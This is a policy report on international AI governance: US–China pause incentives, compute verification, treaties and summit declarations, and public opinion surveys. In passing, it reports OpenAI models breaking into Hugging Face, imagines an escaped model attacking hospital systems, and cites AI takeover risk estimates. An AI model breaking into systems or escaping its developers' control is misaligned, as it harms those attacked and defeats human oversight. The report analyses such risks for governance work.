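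Political scientists disagree about how often this happens. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributed the concern to states' circumstances rather than their preferences. In his account, it blocks cooperation when a rival would lose so little by going to war that it might use its gains to attack. Duncan Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that the problem is serious between two states but shrinks as more join, because a country that rejects a deal in order to hold back one rival may fall behind others that cooperate. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and that Powell's model, though useful, left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains.

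Frontier AI is a hard case on either Powell's or Snidal's account, because two states dominate it and both see military uses. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the premise that AI could greatly amplify a state's power. But the two states may not have the same goal. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI but want to put AI to use. If so, 4 points may overstate what China would gain by racing alone.

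Even if the United States and China both want to limit AI development, they may want different limits. If American models scored 10 on some scale of ability and Chinese models scored 8, a common ceiling of 10 would stop American progress and let China catch up. A freeze on all development would preserve the American lead, so it would appeal much more to Washington than to Beijing. Each government could call its preferred limit an equal one.

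In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a pause that preserves the leader's lead. They assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on expert surveys, and ask how bad a catastrophe must be, compared with the benefit of winning safely, before a state prefers to pause. Their equations give the following thresholds if the winner takes everything and the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both sides make the same choice.

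| | **Leader** | **Follower** |
|---|---|---|
| **Pauses if its rival also pauses** | 0.4 times | 2.8 times |
| **Pauses even if its rival races** | 4.3 times | 13.4 times |

If a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good, the leading state would join a mutual pause but the follower would not, because the follower has a good chance of winning only if it takes risks while the leader is careful. When neither state is ahead, both would join if a catastrophe would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. That threshold falls to 0.8 if the loser still gets 30% of the winner's benefits, so an agreement to share the benefits of AI could make a pause easier to accept.

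These figures assume that nobody catches up during the pause. Under a common ceiling, which would let the follower catch up, it might be keener than the leader to join. Roussel and colleagues also treat the race as a single decision by two unified governments. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group. Still, the follower's reluctance matters because American and Chinese models are now close. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 (Euronews, 2026).

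### What inspectors would have to establish

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to determine whether the computing jobs a state declares are what it says they are, and whether it is running any large jobs it has not declared.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to detect cheating: security features inside AI chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could eventually provide independent evidence, so a state that cheated would have to evade all six. If three independent methods each had a 30% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it about 66% of the time. In the first table, with a penalty of 2 points, a 30% chance of being caught is too low to deter cheating, but 66% is enough.

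### Counting chips

A count of AI chips starts at the few factories that make them. It can show how many new chips a country should have and who bought them, but not what anyone is computing with them, and it can miss chips sold before counting began.

The record of American export controls suggests that governments struggle to keep track of chips. The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs describes an active black market in banned chips, with front companies appearing faster than regulators can respond. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that the bureau responsible for the controls was short of staff and money and mostly investigated violations after the fact. Under a treaty, unlike under export controls, the government receiving the chips would have promised to help, but that promise would be of little use if the same government were organising the smuggling.

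Chips could also report their own location. The proposed Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have security features, which could include regular check-ins with a server to confirm their location. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* questions whether such technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions. The controls would also not cover chips that China makes for itself.

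Even when a chip's location is known, someone other than the buyer may be using it. New American licences for chip sales to China require the customer's users to be identified and unauthorised remote access to be prevented. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes checking the chips' intended use inside China as "structurally very difficult".

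### Monitoring data centres

Satellites can spot a large data centre from its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but they cannot distinguish a banned training run from a million people using a chatbot. For that, inspectors need equipment inside. One method that Baker and colleagues discuss would work roughly like this:

1. The operator declares each computing job and keeps records of it.
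2. Inspectors repeat small parts of the job on separate computers that both sides trust, and check that the results match.
3. Sensors measure the site's power use, from which inspectors estimate how much computing took place in total.
4. If the declared jobs do not add up to the total, the operator has to explain the difference.

The estimate would have to be very accurate. At a site with 100,000 H100 chips, a 1% error could hide the work of 1,000 chips. Even at half their top speed, those 1,000 chips would reach the cap in MIRI's draft treaty in around 12 days.

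Some of these devices could be added to existing chips. Security features inside the chips could give inspectors a clearer view, but they might require new hardware, and China would have to trust US-designed chips to report accurately on Chinese work. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around both the chip features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress. A year after their report, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) stated that the world still lacked such tools.

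### Inspectors, insiders and spies

Inspectors on site can count machines, check seals and compare the wiring with what the operator declared, but they cannot inspect a site they haven't been told about. The MIRI draft therefore provides for challenge inspections, in which one party can demand access to a place it finds suspicious. A state can refuse, but other members may treat the refusal as a sign of guilt.

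A model's abilities are harder to inspect than a building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a model a company uses only internally and keeps secret is harder to monitor than a publicly released one. The most worrying systems may well be internal, since developers could use them to automate research without selling them.

Insiders can reveal things that sensors miss, such as a hidden laboratory or false records. The same catalogue of verification methods estimates that countries could set up whistleblower programmes in less than a year. It suggests guaranteeing whistleblowers asylum and giving them reporting channels that can withstand heavy state surveillance. Inspectors could also interview staff, who may contradict one another or the official account.

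These methods work better when a secret project needs many people. If each of 200 employees had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With 20 employees, it would be 18%. Automated research could therefore make cheating easier to hide by reducing the number of people who know about it. AI systems could keep logs of their research for a trusted inspector to read, but someone would have to make sure the logs were complete.

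Intelligence agencies already watch rival AI programmes and don't need anyone's permission to do so. Inspectors under the MIRI draft would rely heavily on them for leads. But an agency may be unable to show other countries its evidence without exposing its source, and the accused government can dismiss an unsupported accusation as propaganda. Intelligence is therefore more useful for deciding where to send inspectors than for proving a violation.

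### The problem of secrets

A government has good reason to worry that foreign inspectors will also be spies. The most valuable secret in a frontier laboratory is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A rival that copied them would get a working model without paying to train it. The code and training methods could help the rival build its next model. Data centres may also run military or intelligence work, and even a record of their power use could reveal when that work was under way.

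According to Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes, and the US government has little reason to limit American industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. Chatham House concludes that neither country can accept an enforceable agreement now, though a crisis might change that.

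Engineers are trying to design equipment that would let inspectors check whether a rule has been kept without revealing anything else. The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by letting American inspectors X-ray containers leaving a Soviet missile factory, with limits on what the images showed, to check that no banned missile was inside. An AI version might run agreed tests on a model inside a sealed computer and release only the result. Both countries would have to vet the equipment, since a hidden flaw could let one of them steal the model or fake the result.

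Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power, particularly if the device that monitors a chip can also switch it off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### How better methods wear down a cap

Even perfect inspection only confirms that states are keeping the rule as written. Cheating is also getting easier to hide, because training takes fewer chips each year. If the number needed keeps falling by a factor of three a year, a violation that takes 5,000 chips today would take about 185 in three years. The methods Baker and colleagues studied are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. A treaty could lower its cap to keep up, but inspectors would then have to monitor far more sites, including many that do harmless work.

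A cap on training may also miss some of the ways developers have found to improve models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives the example of "reasoning" models, which use extra computation while they work on a problem. Two models with the same initial training can therefore have very different abilities. To account for this, an agreement would need to cover how developers run their models or what the models can do, and both are harder to check than the size of a training run.

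### Could one country pause alone?

If agreements are this hard to verify, a country might consider pausing first. The Center for American Progress reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea in September 2026. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause." In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin called the belief that China would keep racing regardless "complete BS", but nobody has tested either prediction.

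In the dangerous version of the two-state example, a state whose rival is racing gets −2 if it pauses and −1 if it races. Pausing is worse partly because the example assumes that disaster is equally likely with one racer or two. If the second racer added more than 10 percentage points to the risk, a state would do better to stop even if its rival carried on. This is the strongest argument for a unilateral pause, and it is most plausible for a leading state whose own laboratories cause most of the danger.

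A pause might also persuade the rival to follow. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. In the example, if both states would otherwise race, pausing first is worthwhile when the rival is more than 20% likely to follow. The threshold is lower if the first state can quickly reverse its decision. But the rival must also believe in the danger, because a government that puts it at 5% would see the pause as a chance to get ahead.

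During the Cold War, unilateral restraint was followed by a treaty in one case and went unmatched in another. President Nixon gave up America's offensive biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning them followed in 1972. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous programme after signing it. In 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons on its own, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviets resumed in 1987.

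In Astral Codex Ten's imagined dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter argues that a pause might sacrifice little, since existing models would stay in use. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. As an illustration, it suggests that domestic rules might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead. Even if those very uncertain numbers were right, the remaining risk would be enormous. Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead.

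Small steps gain little time. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland's group estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modelled Amodei's proposed waiting period. In their model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and Anthropic's own 14-day version delayed it by 37 days, whereas Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. The modelled delays were this short because researchers could carry on with the previous model.

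Amodei also expects good practices to spread by example, because companies compete for researchers who care about safety. That may work between American laboratories that recruit the same people, but it gives the Chinese government much less reason to follow. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

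A country can prepare for inspections without slowing its AI development. It could install power meters and tamper-proof enclosures in its own data centres, pay experts to try to get around them, and publish the results. This would give its rival no lead, and both governments would have better inspection equipment if they ever began to negotiate.

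## What have governments agreed so far?

Since 2023, governments have produced a human rights treaty, two United Nations bodies and many declarations on AI. None of them limits how powerful a model anyone may train.

Governments' agreements on AI differ in legal force. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. A declaration records what its signers intend, so a government that later changes its mind breaks no law. An understanding between two leaders can be weaker still, since the two sides may never publish a common text.

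### The one treaty, and what it leaves out

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened the first legally binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. The treaty takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members. China did not help draft it.

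Parties to the treaty promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to assess its risks, and to give people it harms a way to complain. Each party must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses it finds incompatible with those values. This is the closest the treaty comes to a pause, but each government decides for itself, and the duty covers how people use AI rather than how developers train it.

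The treaty's exemptions matter more for frontier AI. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to work that protects their national security. Research on unreleased systems is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. A laboratory that trained a very powerful model and kept it for internal use would therefore be exempt from most of the treaty. Parties report to a joint conference, which has no inspectors and cannot impose fines.

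The AI Act binds the EU's 27 member states much more tightly, but it is the internal law of a union that already has its own courts. Some Europeans hoped other countries would copy it. Chatham House finds that this has yet to happen, and that many countries that might have copied it have given up on strict regulation or turned to deals with the United States or China.

### Two UN bodies and a Chinese alternative

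In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The dialogue is an annual meeting where every country can speak. Both deal only with civilian AI, and neither can order a government or a company to do anything.

The United States told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected central control of AI by international bodies, and in February 2026 it was one of two countries to vote against the panel's proposed members. The panel can still publish its findings, but American officials have less reason to accept them.

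Chatham House expects little from either body. The UN cannot override its members on technology, it is cutting its spending, and it works by consensus, which tends to limit agreements to what the least willing country will accept.

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. At a conference in Shanghai a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These countries want access to technology. Few of them have a frontier developer to restrain, and many worry more about being left without AI than about someone else building too much of it.

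### Declarations from Bletchley to Paris

The series of AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where governments acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm.

| Declaration | Signers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley**, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| **Seoul** ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
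| **Paris** summit, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Did not sign | Signed |
| **New Delhi**, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Signed | Signed |
| **Paris Call**, November 2026 | Nine countries on the longest list | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The United States and China both signed the texts agreed at the Bletchley and New Delhi AI summits. Neither text set any limits or provided for inspections.

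The most specific promises came from the Seoul summit, though companies made them rather than governments. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. They were to publish their plans before the next summit, in Paris. Each company chose its own threshold. The ministers in Seoul wanted governments to work out shared thresholds before the Paris summit too, but the statement from that summit contained none.

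The newest declaration is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France presented on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signers, and described the declaration as still open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also listed nine of the ten companies on Canada's list, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI are on both lists.

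The signers made three main commitments:

- They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and publish the results that are not sensitive in a standard format.
- Developers will disclose known risks, accept independent evaluators "where appropriate", and make sure they can shut a model down, even during training or internal use.
- Governments and companies will share warnings of serious incidents, and governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels.

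The shutdown commitment covers work inside the laboratory, which the Council of Europe's treaty mostly does not. But it doesn't require developers to use the off switch they promise to install in any particular situation. On incidents, the signers agreed only to consider "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration sets no deadline for any of this.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version both list verification among the matters that need quick results, but the word is missing from that sentence in the Canadian version, so verification's place in the call is uncertain.

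Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. A bigger weakness is that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion. Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, both belong to the G20, so this would at least put the question to them.

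### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they only touched on AI, and neither government's summary explicitly mentioned technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

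The second meeting, in Washington in September, achieved more. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They announced this in separate texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council expected it "in November 2026". The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said both leaders had agreed on the American term. The difference is trivial in itself, but because the governments announced the deal in different words, they could later disagree about what they promised.

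*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November. The dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, and Bessent expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. According to the same article, Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails when he agreed to the alert system in September.

The channel is still mostly an idea. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. By comparison, when Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in 1963, they specified the cable route and the equipment at each end.

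A hotline helps only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments may also hesitate to report AI incidents because doing so can reveal weaknesses in their own systems. If an American model escaped from a laboratory and started breaking into Chinese hospitals' computer systems, a quick warning could keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack, but it would also reveal that American developers had lost control of a model. Officials would be tempted to delay the warning in the hope of fixing the problem first.

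The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Its main AI result is known from Bessent, who told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and did not want AI to act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how this would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on minimum guardrails, but a news aggregator's report is not enough to establish a second agreement.

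The military understanding covers much more than Biden's agreement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. An officer who approves a hundred targets in an hour because software recommended them would still count as "involved" in each strike. The word "major" would allow small autonomous attacks, and an outsider could rarely check who or what had made a decision. Still, both armies have reasons to keep the promise, because neither wants a machine to start a war by mistake.

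The United States and China continued to compete throughout. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. After the summit, Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes that remain.

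### Guterres's one-year deadline

At the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. Countries could begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

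The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that he wanted common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The scientific panel would give all countries the same evidence, and the Global Dialogue would give each of them a voice. This is a more ambitious use of the two bodies than their mandates suggest.

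The first responses came from the summit. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mottley also wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power, and the summit's closing document urged governments and investors to spend more on AI in the Global South. A framework that offered such help would probably attract many developing countries, but it would appeal less to the United States, which already has the chips.

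The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) compared the speech with Trump's preferred approach, an agreement that American technology executives signed in September and that relies mainly on self-regulation. Not everyone in the industry wants a slowdown, and the heads of Nvidia and Meta would rather continue at full speed.

Guterres will not be there to press the point, because he leaves office at the end of December, according to The Munich Eye's *Antonio Guterres urges AI risk framework within a year at Barbados summit*. An earlier deadline of his is also discouraging. In 2023 he called on states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but in November 2026 he was still asking them to start negotiating.

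### Does it take a crisis?

Chatham House argues that structural barriers make coordinated governance unlikely before something goes wrong, and that a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis in which doing nothing has clearly become worse than cooperating.

Secrecy and rivalry between the United States and China are the most obvious barriers, but Chatham House describes three others that would remain even if the two governments got on better. The first is that international bodies have few means of enforcement, and the United States has withdrawn from several of them. The second is the imbalance between governments and companies. Britain's AI Safety Institute started in 2023 with £100 million for two years, less than the biggest laboratories spend in a week, and regulators often depend on what developers choose to tell them. The third is a loss of common ground about facts, which makes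 it hard for governments to agree on what a model can do, and so on whether it breaks a rule.

Chatham House wrote that competition between the United States and China had brought discussions of global AI governance to a standstill. Since September the two countries have at least agreed to talk, so that part of its assessment is out of date. Its central claim has held up better, because nothing they have announced is enforceable.

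A disaster can speed up diplomacy. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing until Swedish instruments had picked up the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents. The convention did not require any country to close a reactor, though, and it came only after the harm was done.

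An AI crisis could also make cooperation harder. If nobody could tell whether a cyberattack was an accident, the country attacked might blame its rival and speed up its own AI programme. It is unclear how bad an incident would have to be to make governments act. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models alarmed many people in the industry but did not lead governments to limit training.

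Many foreign policy specialists share Chatham House's expectation. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report what such specialists told the Council on Foreign Relations about the world in 2035:

- More than 80% expect AI governance to be fragmented.
- More than 70% see a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change.
- Only 5% expect domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep pace with AI.
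- 75% expect companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over states.

The respondents also picked a deal between the United States and China as the most likely route to a binding agreement, though they don't expect such a deal to happen. Some 54% think dozens of states and other groups will be able to develop frontier AI by 2035, while 46% think only a few will. If the majority is right, a deal between two countries would soon cover too little frontier AI development, so the best time to make one is now.

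The survey is evidence of what specialists expect, and they may be wrong. Think tank analysts and the experts they survey also read much of the same work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it independently.

### Where cooperation has worked

In a commentary on the Beijing summit, Fudan University (2026) is more hopeful, calling the long-term prospects for cooperation between China and the United States promising. It credits the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries. Fudan is a Chinese state university and has reasons to praise the Chinese president's diplomacy, but later events gave its view some support. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported talks between the two governments' teams before the September summit, and the summit then made such talks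 regular.

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI, which China co-sponsored, and then a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries to use AI, which the United States co-sponsored. Government institutes from several countries have also tested models together through an international network that began in 2024 with ten members, including the United States but not China. These tests have shown, for example, how much results can vary with the language of the test. An agreement that relied on tests would need to settle such details first.

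In all these cases governments cooperated without slowing their own developers. Neither a shared test method nor a promise to keep humans in charge of weapons changes who is ahead. These cases are good evidence that rivals can work together on AI when their interests already coincide, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a limit on training, which would require each of them to give something up.

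Two agreements from 1963 fit Chatham House's argument and the more optimistic view, that small agreements prepare the way for larger ones, equally well. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline that June and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in August, but both agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

The plan to exchange methods for testing models before release could show which view is right. Comparing methods is a small concession, but sharing the results would require each government to give up some secrecy about its best models, which neither has yet done. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are expected to be the main topic.

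## Do people want AI governed nationally or internationally?

Governments have so far cooperated on AI without limiting their own developers. Most people would accept either national or international AI rules, and they care more about what the rules are for than about which level they are set at. In the largest recent experiment on this choice, people in five of seven countries modestly preferred international rules, people in China preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. Yet more than three-quarters of Americans say yes when pollsters ask a yes-or-no question about an AI treaty. These results can be consistent because the researchers asked about different things.

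### A direct choice in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults. The survey company Dynata recruited them through online panels in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each from Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied in three ways:

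- **Purpose:** to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or to strengthen technological innovation.
- **Author:** government authorities or technology firms.
- **Level:** national or international.

Respondents were told beforehand that national rules are set by each country, while international rules are "agreed internationally by many countries". They were not told which countries would take part, whether the rules would be binding or whether there would be inspections. Three of the pairs were about AI in the workplace, three about AI in policing and three about AI in warfare. A short text before each set described the benefits and risks.

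The purpose of the rules mattered most to respondents, who chose safety proposals 12.5 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. The gap between international and national rules was only 2.9 points, about the same as the gap between government rules and rules written by firms.

Those gaps understate the head-to-head differences, because the two proposals in a pair were often at the same level. International proposals won about 53% of the time when paired with national ones. Safety proposals won about 61% of the time against proposals for innovation.

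The table shows both gaps in each country, in percentage points. "Unclear" marks a gap small enough to be due to chance.

| Country | International over national rules | Safety over innovation |
|---|---|---|
| **South Africa** | +7.0 | +14.2 |
| **India** | +5.4 | +3.0 (unclear) |
| **Brazil** | +4.6 | +9.3 |
| **Germany** | +4.2 | +21.0 |
| **United Kingdom** | +3.4 | +22.2 |
| **United States** | +0.4 (unclear) | +16.8 |
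| **China** | −4.0 | +1.3 (unclear) |

Among Americans, the true gap probably lies between 1 point in favour of national rules and 2 points in favour of international ones, so a large average preference either way is unlikely. As with any forced choice, though, a small average gap could mean that Americans are divided rather than indifferent.

Respondents in China cared most about who writes the rules. They chose government rules over firms' own rules by about 10 points, the widest such gap among the seven countries. Chinese officials promote AI governance through the UN and their proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, so respondents who chose national rules were probably not just repeating their government's position.

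The overall figure of 2.9 points gives each country about equal weight. Weighting countries by population would shrink the gap to roughly 1 point, mainly because China would count for much more. "People prefer international rules" therefore describes most of the countries in the experiment better than it describes most of the people living in them.

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Americans and Chinese are less keen on international rules because their countries dominate AI. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only two countries, and their people gave different answers. People in Britain, Germany and India preferred international rules, even though those countries also rank in the top ten of the AI index the researchers used.

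Strong support for regulation doesn't explain the pattern either. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a study of 47 countries, 70% of people said AI needs regulation, but only 48% of Indians agreed, the lowest share of any country. Indians were also the least enthusiastic about regulation in the seven-country experiment, yet they favoured international rules more than Germans or Britons did. Chinese respondents were the most enthusiastic about regulation and wanted it to be national.

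### Warfare, policing and work

The preference for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare, at 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. Lundgren and Tallberg point out that military AI has the most obvious cross-border effects. A country can decide how its police use facial recognition, but it can't protect itself from another country's autonomous weapons by regulating its own.

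The experiment did not cover the training of frontier models. If people want international rules because of danger from abroad, the result for frontier AI might be closer to the one for warfare. But this may not hold in China, where respondents strongly preferred national rules for military AI. People there may want to keep national control of a technology because it is powerful. In the United States, the choice between national and international rules made no clear difference even for warfare.

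### What sovereignty has to do with it

Before the experiment, respondents said how far they agreed that their country should work with others to solve global problems, even if this reduced its sovereignty. Those who agreed clearly preferred international AI rules, while those who disagreed had almost no preference.

Surprisingly, people who put sovereignty first did not, on average, choose national rules. This may be because the proposals never mentioned giving up any sovereignty, so an international rule might have sounded like shared standards that each government would apply itself. The analysis also combines all seven countries, so it could hide a stronger preference for national rules among these people in some of them.

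The national results fit each country's general attitude to international cooperation fairly well. Brazilians and Indians were relatively willing to trade sovereignty for cooperation, while Americans were more evenly spread. Other differences between people mattered less. Those with more confidence in the UN were only slightly more supportive of international rules. Left- and right-wing respondents gave similar answers, as did well-educated, high-income professionals and people with none of these advantages.

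### How firm these preferences are

Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Making a proposal international raised its average rating by only 0.06 points. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of 4, so many people who preferred one level of governance could probably accept the other.

The preference for international rules also depended on the order of the topics. It was 2.8 points stronger when a topic came last than when it came first, a difference about as large as the average preference. Some respondents may have been making up their minds as they went along. Lundgren and Tallberg randomized the order, so this should not have biased the averages, but it is a reason not to treat the preference as settled.

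About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, which told them to ignore a question about their news sources and tick only "radio" and "TikTok". Excluding them left the results much the same, if anything slightly clearer. The panels also had too few respondents with little education, particularly in Britain, India and South Africa. To correct for this, Dynata gave some respondents the weight of 16 or 17 people. The direction of the preferences was the same without this weighting.

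### Whom Americans would trust to run advanced AI

Americans look more open to international control in a RAND study. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. They first asked how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee AI systems that "rival or exceed human levels of capability". On a scale up to 10, 78% answered 6 or higher, and 48% answered 10.

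Respondents then chose who they "would trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who picked another option chose one of the two partnerships.

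Of the same people, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher out of 10, and 72% rated their concern about China becoming the leader that highly. People can evidently want their country to lead and still trust organisations that their government does not control alone.

The study is weaker evidence for international control than it first appears. A public-private partnership could include only the US government and American companies. Adding its supporters to those of a multinational partnership produces a majority for sharing control, but not necessarily with other countries. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as no opinion, though some people may have chosen it because they distrusted every organisation on the list.

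Among survey respondents of similar age, sex and income, those who were 5 points more worried about Chinese leadership had about 60% lower odds of choosing a multinational partnership over the US government. Those who rated monitoring 5 points more important had about 60% higher odds. These are associations in a single survey, so they do not prove that changing a person's view of China would change whom they want to oversee AI.

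RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), by the same researchers, had used the leadership ratings to argue that the public agreed with the White House about winning the AI race. Responses to the question about trust suggest that public support for national control is more mixed than that report alone might imply.

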